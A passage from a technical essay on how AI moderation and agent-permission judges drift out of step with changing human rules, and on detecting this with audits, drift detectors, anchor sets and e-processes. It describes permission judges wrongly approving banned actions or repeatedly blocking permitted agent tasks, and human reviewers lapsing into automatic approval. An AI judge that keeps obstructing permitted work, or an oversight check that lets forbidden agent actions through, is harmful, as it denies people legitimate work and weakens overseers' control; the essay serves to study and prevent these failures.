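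A platform can show an allowed post to a reviewer at any time, whereas the court can't observe what a detained person would have done if released. In the running example, reviewing a random 1% of the 90,000 allowed requests would take 900 human decisions a day and find about 19 of the newly forbidden ones. That is far fewer than the 190 appeals that a loosening produces without any sampling, but much better than none.

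### When an AI agent asks for permission

This asymmetry is greater for a permission judge, because its approval lets an action go ahead. If the judge still approves a software package that the company has banned for containing malicious code, no person sees the request, and the installation may finish within seconds. Someone can uninstall the package later, but by then the code may have copied passwords or customer data.

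The main harm of an outdated refusal is that it blocks useful work. *Jev-Guard* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) compared two permission judges on 64 ordinary tasks in simulated workspace, banking, travel and Slack environments. The paper's own judge stopped 25 actions, and the agent completed 51 tasks under it. When a general language model was the judge, it stopped three actions and the agent completed 57 tasks. The difference in completed tasks is small enough to be chance, and these refusals were not outdated, because no rule changed during the test. The study also had no labels showing which refusals were mistaken. Still, the 25 refusals occurred in only ten tasks, so a judge with one wrong rule might obstruct the same task several times.

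Refusals produce labels only if a person sees them. If the judge sends each one to a person, a loosening could yield up to 1,900 corrections a day, which would take almost 16 hours at thirty seconds each. As requests pile up, people also become less careful, as Anthropic's testers did, or switch on automatic approval to stop the prompts. Outdated refusals can then lead indirectly to dangerous approvals. If the judge sends its refusals only to the agent, no person sees the mistakes, and a loosening goes as unnoticed as a tightening.

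### When wrongful blocking does more harm

A rough way to compare the two failures is to multiply the errors per day by the number of days they continue and the harm each one does. Suppose the judge makes 1,900 errors a day in either case. After a loosening, 190 appeals a day might lead a team to find the problem within two days, by which time the judge has wrongly blocked 3,800 requests. A missed tightening might last six weeks, during which the judge wrongly approves 79,800. The loosening would then be the worse failure only if a wrongful block did more than 21 times as much harm as a wrongful approval.

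Urgent speech can meet that condition. A platform might ban advice on disinfecting water at home, then allow it when a flood contaminates a city's supply. People need the advice for a few days, so if an outdated judge keeps removing it, a successful appeal the following week doesn't help anyone who has already drunk the water. A permission judge can cause the same kind of harm. If a company newly authorises its security agent to disconnect a compromised server without waiting for a manager, an outdated refusal overnight gives the attacker several more hours.

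Wrongful blocks can also repeatedly hit the same people or content, as when Facebook's systems kept removing a cartoon about police violence in Colombia. In January 2025 the digital rights group EFF pointed to reports that moderation "mistakes" had heavily censored LGBTQ+ content. It did not say that outdated rules were the cause, but a judge that still applied the old rules after they were loosened could produce the same pattern. People who lose post after post may stop appealing or stop posting about the subject. The 190 daily signals would then dwindle even though the judge had not improved.

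### Tests with deleted and added rules

Supplying the policy as text should prevent both errors, but judges don't always follow a change in the text. *LPG* tested this by deleting only the rule or rules that the content broke and leaving the rest of the list in place. DynaGuard-8B, a specialised guard model, switched to "safe" in only 36% of cases. Qwen3-4B, a general language model, switched in 64% of cases, and in 82% with its reasoning mode, which works through the problem before answering.

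When the researchers deleted the entire list, all three models called nearly everything safe. DynaGuard's low figure therefore suggests that it often still answered "unsafe" as long as other rules were present, even though none of them was supposed to cover the case. Some of those rules may have overlapped with the deleted one, which would make "unsafe" correct. But overlap can't easily explain the gap between 36% and 82%, because the models were tested with the same kind of deletion. Qwen3-4B's 64% is harder to interpret because its F1 score with the full policy was only 26.9%. It was poor at recognising violations, and a model that readily answers "safe" can do well on this test even if its answers don't depend on which rule was deleted.

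The test is good evidence that deleting a rule from the text may fail to loosen a judge, but it covers only deletion. Overseers often loosen a rule by adding an explicit permission, such as the exception for discussing Öcalan's prison conditions, and a judge may respond more reliably to an added permission than to a missing prohibition.

Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, tested loosened wording by asking four language models to judge records of agents' actions under a strict policy and then a lenient one, which, for example, replaced "any violation" with "clear and significant violations". Between 32% and 71% of verdicts changed, nearly all from unsafe to safe, so the judges responded in the right direction. It is less clear whether they changed the right verdicts. In the pool of cases drawn for this test, human labels under strict and lenient standards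 differed for half. If the tested cases kept that balance, about 50% of verdicts should have changed, so 71% is too many and 32% too few.

Weng and colleagues also reworded the policy without changing its meaning, which reversed up to 9.1% of verdicts on top of the judges' ordinary variation. At that rate, an edit meant to affect 2,000 requests a day could disturb almost 9,000 others. The researchers deliberately included many ambiguous cases, so the number in ordinary use would probably be lower.

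For added rules, the closest match to the deletion test comes from Bai, He and colleagues (2026), in *SingGuard*. Like other policy-flip benchmarks, such as *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026), theirs includes cases whose right verdict depends on the supplied policy. It contains 500 cases of each of four kinds, and the results for a general model and for the slow, reasoning version of their own guardrail were as follows:

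| Usual verdict on the content | Right verdict under the supplied rules | Qwen3-VL-8B correct | SingGuard-slow correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Unsafe (tightening) | 38.0% | 57.0% |
| Unsafe | Safe (loosening) | 73.8% | 72.2% |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | 52.4% | 75.8% |
| Safe | Safe | 94.4% | 91.6% |

Both models did worse on tightenings than on loosenings, but mainly because they tend to answer "safe" under any rules. When the right verdict was "unsafe", SingGuard-slow lost 18.8 points if the content was usually safe. When the right verdict was "safe", it lost 19.4 points if the content was usually unsafe. So the two kinds of reversal were about equally hard for it. For Qwen3-VL-8B the losses were 14.4 and 20.6 points, so loosening was the harder reversal on this measure. *POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found a similar tendency among 19 guardrails, which often erred towards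 missing violations rather than raising false alarms.

The lean still matters to anyone enforcing a new prohibition. Even when given the rule, Qwen3-VL-8B let through about six in ten newly forbidden items, and SingGuard-slow about four in ten. Language models proposed and checked the rules in these cases, so performance could differ on rules written by a company's policy staff. The percentages also aren't comparable with those from *LPG*, which used other cases and mostly other models.

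A judge can also catch every newly forbidden case by blocking too much. Hu and colleagues shortened the time for which an agent may keep data from 90 days to 30. One of their model's two outputs still labelled all six newly forbidden actions compliant. The other marked all six unsafe, but it also marked as unsafe six actions that kept data for only 14 days, which both limits allow. Twelve cases are too few to show how common this is, but they illustrate why a tightened rule needs to be tested on permitted cases as well as forbidden ones.

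### Meta's loosening of January 2025

In January 2025, Meta loosened its hateful-conduct rules to let users call gay people mentally ill but kept its bans on slurs and Holocaust denial, Ortutay reports. It also changed how it enforced its other rules, focusing its automated systems on illegal and high-severity violations and relying more on user reports for the rest.

Meta said staff audited its existing automated judges, turned off those that made too many mistakes and raised the confidence that others needed before removing a post. It also began requiring several layers of review for some removals. The company had estimated that one or two in every ten removals in December 2024 may have been mistakes. It said that mistakes in the United States had fallen by half by the end of March 2025, and later put the reduction at more than 75%.

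An outdated judge would have produced more successful appeals after Meta loosened its rules. Meta instead reported fewer appeals and fewer restored posts, which is consistent with it removing far fewer posts. EMARKETER's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals* reports that, across Facebook and Instagram, removals for hateful conduct fell from 7.4 million in the first quarter of 2024 to 3.4 million a year later, and action on bullying fell from 7.9 million to 5.1 million posts. If the error rate stayed the same, the 54% fall in hateful conduct removals would by itself have cut mistaken removals in that category by 54%. The digital rights organisation SMEX makes this argument, calling the reduction in mistakes a by-product of weaker proactive enforcement. The falls in removals and mistakes are only roughly comparable, because Meta's figure for mistakes covers only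 the United States and a different period.

Precision would help distinguish better decisions from fewer decisions, but Meta first published it for the third quarter of 2025. *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) puts it above 90% on Facebook and above 87% on Instagram. These figures are consistent with some improvement since December 2024, when an estimate implied precision of 80% to 90%, though that estimate was rough.

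When rules are loosened, raising the judge's blocking threshold is a quick remedy because it reduces blocks of every kind, including the outdated ones. But the judge then also misses more of what is still forbidden. Meta attributed an increase in violent and graphic content on Facebook to its efforts to reduce mistakes. No equally simple adjustment works when rules are tightened. Lowering the threshold makes the judge block more of the posts it already scored as suspicious, but newly forbidden posts may still score near zero.

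Bullying and harassment rose from 0.06–0.07% of views on Facebook to 0.07–0.08% in the first quarter of 2025, or by roughly one view in every 10,000. Meta attributed this to a spike in the sharing of such content in March. Weaker proactive enforcement could have had the same effect, and one quarter's figures can't separate the two. Prevalence kept moving afterwards, for reasons that Meta gives in its other 2025 reports, in Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) and in Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026):

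| Quarter | Change in prevalence | Meta's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Q2 2025 | Nudity and sexual activity on Instagram appeared to rise | Better measurement, with no real increase in views |
| Q3 2025 | Bullying on Facebook rose | Largely new reviewer training and workflows, which changed how samples were labelled |
| Q4 2025 | Violent content on Facebook fell from 0.19–0.20% to 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to detection technology |
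| Q2 2026 | Violent content on Facebook rose from 0.15–0.16% in Q4 2025 to 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |

A change in the rule can move the same figure, because prevalence counts only what the current rule forbids. Suppose that 70 in every 100,000 views go to hateful posts, and a looser rule then permits the posts that account for 20 of those views. Prevalence drops from 0.07% to 0.05%, although users see what they saw before. If weaker enforcement then lets through another 20 views of posts that are still forbidden, prevalence returns to 0.07%. But views of posts forbidden under the new rule have risen by 40%, and 90 in every 100,000 views now go to posts that the old rule prohibited.

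This may be part of a dispute described in The Star's *Watchdog* (2026). The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, found that racist and gendered abuse of US lawmakers jumped after Meta eased its moderation. Meta replied that the prevalence of hateful conduct did not increase throughout 2025. Both can be true, since the new rule no longer counts some abuse as hateful conduct, and abuse of lawmakers could rise sharply without noticeably changing an average over all views.

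To separate the causes, Meta could have reviewers label the same sample of views under both the old and the new rule. The difference between the two results would show the effect of the rule change, and the old-rule figure could extend the earlier series if reviewers still applied that rule as before. The choice of labeller will matter more as models take over this work too. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (2026) describes a system in which a language model labels the sampled views using a written policy, and Meta planned to use AI tools in its own prevalence measurements, starting with its next reports. If the labelling model misses a tightened rule just as the enforcement judge does, measured prevalence will stay flat while newly forbidden posts remain online.

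## Detecting that human decisions have moved away from the judge

Suppose a company's security reviewers become warier of software packages from unknown publishers, but nobody rewrites the rules or tells the engineers who maintain the permission judge. The company's agents send the same kinds of requests as before, and the judge approves the same share of them with the same confidence. To detect the change, the engineers have to ask people for new decisions on some of the requests and compare those decisions with the judge's.

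### Why the incoming cases don't reveal the change

Many monitoring tools compare this week's cases, or a model's scores on them, with those from an earlier period. A judge's score depends only on the case. If the distribution of cases, P(x), stays the same, so do the distribution of scores, the judge's average confidence and the share of requests it blocks, even if the overseers would now decide the same cases differently.

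Solozobov (2026), in *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*, tested label-free monitoring on 1.37 million Lending Club loans. The three tests changed the borrower information, the loan outcomes, or both. Four monitors tracked the borrower information and the model's scores, uncertainty and confidence. When only the outcomes changed, every monitor necessarily gave exactly the same reading as on the original data, because none of them used the outcomes. Better statistics can't solve this problem for the same reason.

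When the right answers change, the cases sometimes change too. For example, advertisers who hear about a ban may reword their adverts. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) notes that monitoring without labels can detect drift only when the inputs change too. But inputs also change for many harmless reasons. Solozobov cites a study of supply-chain models in which every statistical test found a highly significant change in the inputs and none of the changes mattered in practice. An unusual week of cases is therefore a good reason to collect some labels, but labels are still worth collecting in ordinary weeks because the right answers can change while the inputs stay the same.

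### Three ways to monitor the error rate

Once reviewers have labelled some cases, the engineers have a series of 0s and 1s, where 0 means the reviewer agreed with the judge and 1 means they disagreed. A drift detector is a rule for deciding when the 1s have become too frequent to be explained by chance.

In 2004 Gama, Medas and colleagues, in *Learning with Drift Detection*, proposed the Drift Detection Method. After i labelled cases, it calculates the error rate so far, p_i, and its standard deviation:

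s_i = √(p_i(1 − p_i)/i)

It also stores the values of p and s from the moment when their sum was lowest, as p_min and s_min. It then compares the current sum with two limits:

- warning if p_i + s_i ≥ p_min + 2s_min
- alarm if p_i + s_i ≥ p_min + 3s_min

If the error rate falls again after a warning, the method treats the warning as false. If an alarm follows, it treats the warning as the start of the change and trains a new model on the cases since then. A short gap between warning and alarm suggests a sudden change, and a long gap suggests a gradual one.

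Suppose the warier reviewers from the example audit 50 software installation requests a day and become stricter after the fourth day. The engineers update the calculation each evening.

| Day | Disagreements in 50 | Error rate so far (p) | p + s | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 6.0% | 9.4% | |
| 2 | 2 | 5.0% | 7.2% | |
| 3 | 2 | 4.7% | 6.4% | |
| 4 | 2 | 4.5% | 6.0% | Lowest so far |
| 5 | 6 | 6.0% | 7.5% | Warning |
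| 6 | 5 | 6.7% | 8.1% | Warning |
| 7 | 7 | 7.7% | 9.1% | Alarm |

On day 4, p_min is 4.5% and s_min is 1.47 percentage points, so the warning limit is 7.4% and the alarm limit is 8.9%. The alarm comes three days after the change. It shows only that disagreements have become more common. A supplier's update to the model behind the judge or a run of harder requests could have produced the same series.

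The method works less well for small changes, because p includes every label since the start. In the running example, the judge's error rate rises from 5% to 6.8%. If the engineers already have 1,000 labels with a 5% error rate, the warning limit is 6.4% and the alarm limit is 7.1%. The old labels hold the average down, so the warning takes about 900 more labels. The alarm may never come, because even after many thousands of labels p + s would be slightly below 6.9%, unless chance pushed it higher.

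False alarms are a problem too. Gama, Medas and colleagues designed the method for a model that keeps learning, whose error rate should fall over time. A judge that nobody is updating doesn't improve, so its lowest error rate is partly due to chance, and the limits based on it are too low. The scikit-multiflow version, *skmultiflow.drift_detection.DDM*, starts checking after 30 cases by default. A judge with a 5% error rate has a 21% chance of making no mistakes in those 30 cases. Both p_min and s_min are then zero, so the next mistake triggers an alarm. For an accurate judge, the engineers should wait for a few hundred labels before checking.

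The Page-Hinkley test adds up small excesses over the usual error rate. With x_t as the result for case t (0 or 1) and x̄_t as the average up to that point, it calculates

m_T = Σ (x_t − x̄_t − δ), summed from t = 1 to T

and raises an alarm when m_T exceeds its own lowest value so far by more than λ. While the judge's error rate is stable, each case lowers the sum by δ on average, so the sum stays close to its minimum. After the rate rises, the sum starts to climb.

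The engineers choose δ, the size of increase they will ignore, and λ, the limit that triggers the alarm. Suppose they set δ to 0.005 and λ to 20, and the average stays near 5%. After the change, each label adds about 0.068 − 0.05 − 0.005 = 0.013 to the sum, so the alarm takes roughly 1,500 labels, or eight days at 200 a day. Halving λ would halve the wait, but Gama and colleagues note in their later survey that lower limits also cause more false alarms. If the engineers set δ above 0.018, the sum wouldn't climb, and they would probably never detect this change.

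Bifet and Gavaldà (2007), in *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing*, introduced ADWIN, which doesn't need a fixed window. This is useful because, as *The Window Dilemma* (2026) explains, fast drift calls for a small window and slow drift for a large one, and most detectors leave the choice to the user. ADWIN keeps the n most recent results and tries different ways of cutting them into an older part with n₀ results and a newer part with n₁. If the average error rates of the two parts differ by more than

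ε = √((1/2m) × ln(4n/α)), where 1/m = 1/n₀ + 1/n₁

it concludes that the rate has changed and drops the older part. Here α controls the risk of a false alarm. The window therefore grows while the judge is stable and shrinks after a change.

ADWIN has mathematical limits on its rates of false alarms and missed changes, but this form needs a lot of labels. With 1,000 results in each part and α at 0.05, the error rates have to differ by 10.9 percentage points for it to detect a change. Detecting a difference of 1.8 points would take about 49,000 results in each part. Versions that account for how rarely the judge errs need fewer, but still thousands.

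### How well detectors perform

Cerqueira and colleagues compared 14 detectors on seven real datasets, into which they inserted changes at random moments. The test most like a rule change took every case of one class and gave it the label of another, leaving the case itself as it was. The researchers ran 50 trials for each dataset and counted an alarm as correct if it came within a set number of cases after the change, between 500 and 2,500 depending on the dataset. Results for some of the detectors were as follows:

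| Detector | F1, sudden change | Sudden changes found | Gradual changes found | Alarms that were correct, gradual change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEED | 0.37 | 58% | 59% | 23% |
| STEPD | 0.33 | 58% | 54% | 23% |
| ADWIN | 0.16 | 47% | 27% | 5% |
| GMA | 0.15 | 100% | 100% | 8% |
| Drift Detection Method | 0.09 | 21% | 78% | 6% |
| Page-Hinkley | 0.09 | 7% | 5% | 5% |
| ABCD(X), inputs only | 0.0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

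Both missed changes and false alarms lower the F1 score. ABCD(X), which uses only the inputs, scored 0.98 when the researchers suddenly shuffled the input columns but zero when they changed the labels. GMA found every change, but more than nine in ten of its alarms in the gradual test were false, so a team that investigated each alarm would soon stop taking them seriously.

STEPD was among the best detectors. According to Lu and colleagues, it uses an ordinary statistical test for two proportions to compare the judge's accuracy in a recent window with its overall accuracy. It gives a warning at a significance level of 0.05 and an alarm at 0.003. Cerqueira and colleagues attribute much of its success to careful tuning of its settings.

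These scores may not carry over to a learned judge. The classifier in the benchmark kept learning from each new label, so its errors would have faded as it learned the new answers. An outdated judge repeats the same mistakes, which should make the change easier to detect. But the benchmark reversed a whole class of cases and gave the detectors an immediate label for every case, which *Time to Retrain?* (2024) calls unrealistic in production. A rule change that affects 2% of requests, audited with 200 labels a day, is much harder to detect.

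The choice of classifier also mattered. On one dataset, Page-Hinkley's F1 score ranged from 0.0 to 0.78 across the five learning algorithms it monitored. Engineers would be sensible to test a detector on their own judge before relying on it. They can take stored audit results, invent a rule, reverse the labels it would affect from a chosen date onwards, and count how many days the detector takes to respond.

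### How many labels an audit needs

If the engineers check the judge once, after collecting a fixed number of labels, they can calculate how many they need. Let a₀ be the old agreement rate and a₁ the new one. For a one-sided test with a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting the drop, the number of random labels is approximately

n = [(1.645√(a₀(1 − a₀)) + 0.842√(a₁(1 − a₁))) / (a₀ − a₁)]²

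With a₀ = 0.95 and a₁ = 0.932, this comes to about 1,000 labels, or five days at 200 a day. In that time the outdated judge makes 9,000 extra errors. The formula assumes the engineers know the old rate exactly. If they have to estimate it from an earlier sample of the same size, each sample needs about 2,100 labels. If they check the results every day and stop as soon as the test is significant, they need a test that stays valid under repeated checking.

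Random sampling needs so many labels because the new rule affects very few of the sampled requests. In a random sample of 1,000, it affects about 20. The judge used to get one of those wrong and now gets 19 wrong. It still gets about 49 of the other 980 wrong, so its total errors rise from 50 to 68, and chance alone often moves that total by seven or more.

If the engineers could pick out the affected requests, 20 labels would be plenty. They would expect about 19 disagreements, compared with one under the old standard. Even five labels would be enough, because three or more disagreements would be almost certain after the change but would occur in about one in 900 samples of five if nothing had changed.

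In practice a search also returns unaffected requests, and the number of labels needed depends heavily on how many:

| Share of the searched requests that the change affects | Error rate after the change | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2% (no search, all requests) | 6.8% | about 1,000 |
| 5% | 9.5% | about 180 |
| 10% | 14% | about 50 |
| 20% | 23% | about 16 |

A crude search for the type of request affected is worth doing. If all the affected requests are software installations, and installations make up a tenth of all requests, then auditing only installations raises the share of affected requests in the audit from 2% to 20% and cuts the number of labels needed from 1,000 to about 16.

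A team that audits only installations learns nothing about other requests. A stratified audit covers both by dividing the requests into groups and sampling each separately. Suppose reviewers label 100 installations and 100 other requests each day. After the change, they should disagree with the judge on about 23 of the installations and 5 of the others, which makes the change obvious on the first day. To estimate the overall error rate, the engineers weight each group by its share of all requests, which gives 0.1 × 23% + 0.9 × 5% = 6.8%. Without the weights they would get 14%, because installations make up half the sample but only a tenth of the requests.

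Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, go further by favouring cases within each group that the model's own scores suggest are likely to be errors. The calculation corrects for this, so a case with twice the usual chance of selection counts half as much. On a set of handwritten digits where the model was wrong 1% of the time, 100 labels chosen this way gave as precise an estimate as about 900 random ones. The gain was much smaller on credit default data, where 500 labels gave the same precision as about 700 random ones. On a breast cancer dataset, choosing cases by score without dividing them into groups was slightly worse than random sampling.

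This approach works poorly when a standard changes unannounced, because an outdated judge is likely to be confident about the answers that are now wrong. If confident approvals have a tenth of the usual chance of selection, a sample of 1,000 might contain two affected requests instead of 20. The estimate would still be right on average, but it would vary widely between samples because each of those errors would count ten times. Engineers who want to detect drift should therefore choose groups by subject, such as the clause that applies or the type of action, and give confident verdicts a fair share of the labels.

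### When nobody knows where to look

The engineers can't target the right group if they don't know what changed. In *An Adaptive Sampling Framework for Detecting Localized Concept Drift under Label Scarcity*, Pyeon, Cacciarelli and Paynabar (2025) divide a small labelling budget in two. One part goes to areas close to cases where the model has made large errors. The rest goes to areas that nobody has checked recently. An area's chance of selection rises with the time since its last check, so none goes unchecked for ever. The researchers recommend using about 20% to 50% of the labels for the second part.

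They tested the method on simulated problems in which the right answer changed in 1% of the input space, with 20 labels at each step. In one illustrated run, the change came at step 30, and by step 38 the labels had concentrated around the changed region. The method also needed fewer labels than the alternatives they tried. However, their models used two to eight inputs to predict a number, so the input space was easy to divide into a grid. Permission requests and social media posts have no natural grid, so engineers would have to group them by topic or similarity.

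Suppose the 100,000 daily requests are sorted into 100 groups of 1,000, and reviewers label two requests from each group every day. If the change affects every request in two of the groups, the reviewers have a 99% chance of disagreeing with the judge on both requests from at least one of them. An unaffected group produces two disagreements by chance once in 400 days, so the other 98 groups together give a false lead about every four days. Ten more labels from a group with two disagreements are enough to tell a real change from a false lead. With 200 labels a day, this method could reveal the change in a day or two, while a simple random sample would take five days.

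The result depends on how well the groups match the change. If the 2,000 affected requests were spread evenly over all 100 groups, the error rate in each would rise only to 6.8%, and grouping would not help. A change in how reviewers treat sarcasm might be spread this way, since sarcastic posts appear under every topic.

Another way to find cases for reviewers to check is to train a second judge on recent human decisions alone, run both judges on the same traffic, and select the cases on which they disagree. Gama and colleagues describe a detector of this kind, which pairs a stable model trained on a long history with a reactive model trained on a short recent period. The second judge will make more mistakes because it has less training data, and it can reveal a change only if the recent decisions include some affected cases. If those decisions came mainly from appeals, it would probably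 miss a tightened standard, for the same reasons that selective labels are a problem in retraining.

### Late labels and reviewers who disagree

The calculations so far assume that labels arrive as soon as the engineers ask for them. In fraud detection, according to Solozobov, it can take 30 to 180 days to learn whether a transaction was fraudulent, and in consumer credit it can take 12 to 36 months to learn whether a borrower repaid. For a learned judge, the delay is usually the reviewers' backlog. A week's backlog on top of five days' sampling would raise the number of extra errors from 9,000 to 21,600. A platform can avoid most of this increase by sending audit cases to the front of the queue.

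*Concept Drift and Covariate Shift Detection Ensemble with Lagged Labels* (Xu and Klabjan, 2020) deals with unavoidable label delays by calculating the error rate from older batches whose labels have arrived, with more weight on the recent ones. It combines this rate with five other signals, including the model's uncertainty and the difference between new cases and the training data, which can give earlier hints of drift. Only two of the six signals use labels, so a simple majority vote could miss a change that affected only the right answers. For a learned judge, the delayed error rate should therefore be able to trigger an alarm by itself.

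Late labels can also mislead. Reviewers tend to finish easy cases first and pass difficult ones to a colleague, so the first labels may show more agreement than the whole batch will. A label also reflects the standard in force when the reviewer decides, which may differ from the standard when the case arrived. If a request arrives on Monday, the standard changes on Wednesday and a reviewer decides on Friday, the disagreement is real evidence of drift, but it would be wrong to date the change to Monday. The engineers should store both the arrival date and the decision date, and track the error rate by decision date.

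Disagreement among reviewers limits what an audit can measure. Suppose a large panel would settle every case correctly, but an individual reviewer disagrees with the panel 10% of the time. Even a perfect judge would then agree with individual reviewers only 90% of the time. In the running example, if the judge's agreement with the panel falls from 95% to 93.2%, its measured agreement with single reviewers falls from 86% to 84.6%. The drop is smaller and the noise is greater, so the engineers need about 3,700 labels to detect it instead of 1,000.

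To detect drift, labeling many cases once each is a better use of reviewers' time than having three reviewers decide each case by majority, as long as a second reviewer repeats some of the cases so that the engineers know how large the noise is. Majority voting reduces the number of cases needed to about 1,600 but raises the number of labels to almost 4,800. This comparison assumes that reviewers make mistakes independently. If they tend to go wrong on the same difficult cases, a majority vote helps even less.

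Disagreement among reviewers can be a sign of gradual drift. If half of them have adopted a stricter standard, two randomly chosen reviewers will disagree on about half of the affected cases, which is easy to see within a group of similar requests. But this disagreement disappears once all the reviewers have switched, and by then the judge is wrong on nearly all of those cases.

### Appeals, overturned decisions and overrides

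Organisations can use some human decisions they already collect, at no extra cost. Solozobov lists rejection rates and the volume of manual reviews among the signals that companies use when labels are late, and warns that these signals can miss a gradual change that stays within the normal range. Appeals are more informative because a person reconsiders the case, but they come only from people whose posts or requests the judge blocked.

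The overturn rate, the share of appeals that succeed, shows how strong this bias is. Suppose that people appeal one in ten wrongful blocks and one in thirty correct ones, and that reviewers decide every appeal correctly under the new standard. With the 10,000 daily blocks in the running example, the figures would be:

| | Before the change | After a tightening | After a loosening |
|---|---|---|---|
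| Appeals against wrongful blocks | 100 | 90 | 290 |
| Appeals against correct blocks | 300 | 303 | 237 |
| Overturn rate | 25% | 23% | 55% |

The overturn rate more than doubles within a day when overseers loosen their standards, but it falls slightly when they tighten them, so the judge appears to have improved. The rate can also change when the standards stay the same, for example if a platform makes its appeal form harder to find and only people with strong cases persist.

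Overrides, in which a reviewer or user reverses the judge's verdict, also understate real disagreement, because people who see the verdict before deciding often defer to it. And if the judge passes only its refusals to a person, nobody can override an approval. If overrides of one type of refusal suddenly become more common, the engineers can ask reviewers to decide 20 of those requests without seeing the judge's verdict. Unreviewed approvals produce no overrides to trigger such a check, so most of the random audit labels should go to cases that the judge allowed.

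## Telling a changed judge from changed overseers or changed cases

When an audit finds that reviewers disagree with the judge more often than before, the overseers' standard may have changed, as it did when the security reviewers became warier of unknown publishers. The company's agents may also have started sending harder requests, or the judge itself may have changed even though no one at the company modified it.

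If the overseers' standard changed, the engineers need to correct the existing labels, and if the requests changed, they need to add more. If the judge itself changed, for example through a model update, the labels are still valid, and the engineers should return to the earlier version or correct for the new one's bias. Paying reviewers for thousands of new labels would then waste money.

### Judges that change without notice

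A company that trains and runs its own judge knows when the judge changes. Many companies instead use a provider's model, which the provider can change at any time. OpenAI, for example, tells users of its moderation service that it plans to keep upgrading the model, so rules that depend on the model's scores may need recalibrating. A customer that blocks every post scoring above 0.8 could start blocking more posts, or fewer, without having changed anything.

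*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) defines a silent update as a change in behaviour that the provider doesn't publicly link to a named version and a date. The cause can be a new model, system prompt, safety filter or way of routing requests. Abraham and Bucknall checked nine providers, all of which give their models dated or numbered names. Only five document a name that customers can use to stay on one fixed version, and only two publish a list of which version each general name currently refers to. DeepSeek has replaced the model behind the name "deepseek-chat" several times since May 2024.

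Such changes seem to be fairly common. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes hourly checks on 189 commercial model services over more than four months. The checks found 37 suspected changes at 29 of the services. The researchers looked for shifts in the probabilities a model gives to possible next words, so some of these changes may have had little effect on the models' answers.

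In other cases the effect on verdicts is plain. Vasilyev (2026), in *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, asked five chatbot configurations twice a day for 30 days to score 40 actions by US presidents from −5 (very harmful) to +5 (very beneficial). On 27 September 2026, halfway through the study, Mistral moved the account to a new version of its chat service. The main visible sign of the switch was a renamed option. The average distance of Mistral's scores from zero fell from 3.20 to 2.50. Its stated confidence fell from 4.05 to 2.92 out of 5, and was lower on every day after the switch than on any day before it. The questions stayed the same and the other chatbots drifted much less over the month, so political news is an unlikely explanation.

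Claude Opus 5 also changed for five days in mid-September. On those days, 8% or 14% of its scores were zero, depending on the effort setting, compared with 2.5% or less on other days. Vasilyev found no sign of the change in the interface and doesn't know the cause. These were consumer chat services, where users can't lock the model version, so companies that pay for a locked version may see fewer such shifts.

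### Re-scoring a fixed set of cases

Vasilyev could detect these changes because the chatbots scored the same items every day. Engineers can apply this idea to a learned judge by re-testing it from time to time on an anchor set, which is a fixed set of cases with human labels. Since the cases and labels stay the same, a lasting change in the judge's results means the judge has changed. Harder incoming requests can't affect the results because they aren't in the set.

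In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) compared 12 language models as graders of student essays, including five pairs of older and newer versions of the same model. In all five, the newer version was noticeably harsher or more lenient. The largest difference was 133 points on a 1,000-point scale, so a school that switched between those versions would have seen its average score fall by that much even if its students wrote just as well as before. Scoring the same 20 essays with both versions detected four of the five differences at least 86% of the time. Detecting the smallest, 19 points, took about 100 essays.

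During the study, the provider cut off access to one of the models. Engineers should therefore store the current judge's verdicts on the anchor set, because they may not be able to run that version later.

### Checking every day without constant false alarms

A provider can change a judge on any day, so engineers need to check often. Ordinary significance tests don't account for repeated checks. A test with a 5% false alarm rate has that rate if someone runs it once, but rerunning it after every new result makes a false alarm much more likely. Scientists make the same mistake. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) cites a survey of more than 2,000 psychologists in which 56% admitted checking whether their results were significant before deciding whether to collect more data.

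An e-process is a running measure of evidence that stays valid however often people look at it. *E-values as statistical evidence* (Chugg, Ramdas and Grünwald, 2026) explains it as a betting game. A gambler starts with $1 and repeatedly bets against the claim that nothing has changed. If the claim is true, the odds are fair or worse, so no strategy can be expected to make money. If the gambler gets rich, the claim is probably false. By Ville's inequality, if nothing has changed, the probability that the gambler's wealth ever reaches 1/α dollars is at most α. An alarm set at $20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever going off by mistake, even if the engineers check it every hour for years.

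Suppose a permission judge disagrees with the human label on 5% of its anchors. Starting with $1, the engineers repeatedly pick an anchor at random, have the judge decide it again, and bet that the disagreement rate has risen to 10%. Each disagreement multiplies the money by 0.10/0.05 = 2, and each agreement multiplies it by 0.90/0.95 ≈ 0.947. If the rate is still 5%, the average multiplier is 0.05 × 2 + 0.95 × 0.947 = 1, so the bet is fair. After 60 decisions, the expected three disagreements would leave about 37 cents, while ten would leave about $69, above the $20 alarm.

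A small sum doesn't show that the judge is unchanged, because the gambler may have chosen a poor bet. If the disagreement rate rose to only 6.8%, a bet on 10% would still slowly lose money. In practice, monitoring software adjusts its bets as results come in.

### Li's test for a changed judge

*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) combines an anchor set with e-processes. It considers a company that uses a language model to grade its chatbot's answers. A cheap judge scores every answer, and a more accurate but more expensive judge scores a sample. The main monitor, which is a set of e-processes, raises an alarm when the scores for a topic fall. The alarm could mean that the chatbot is giving worse answers, which is a change in the cases, or that the expensive judge has become harsher.

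To find out which, the company sets aside a number of anchors before monitoring begins and freezes their human labels. After every few answers, the software picks one anchor a at random and has the current judge score it again. With both the judge's score y(a) and the human label h(a) on a scale from 0 to 1, it calculates the gap

g = (y(a) − h(a) + 1) / 2

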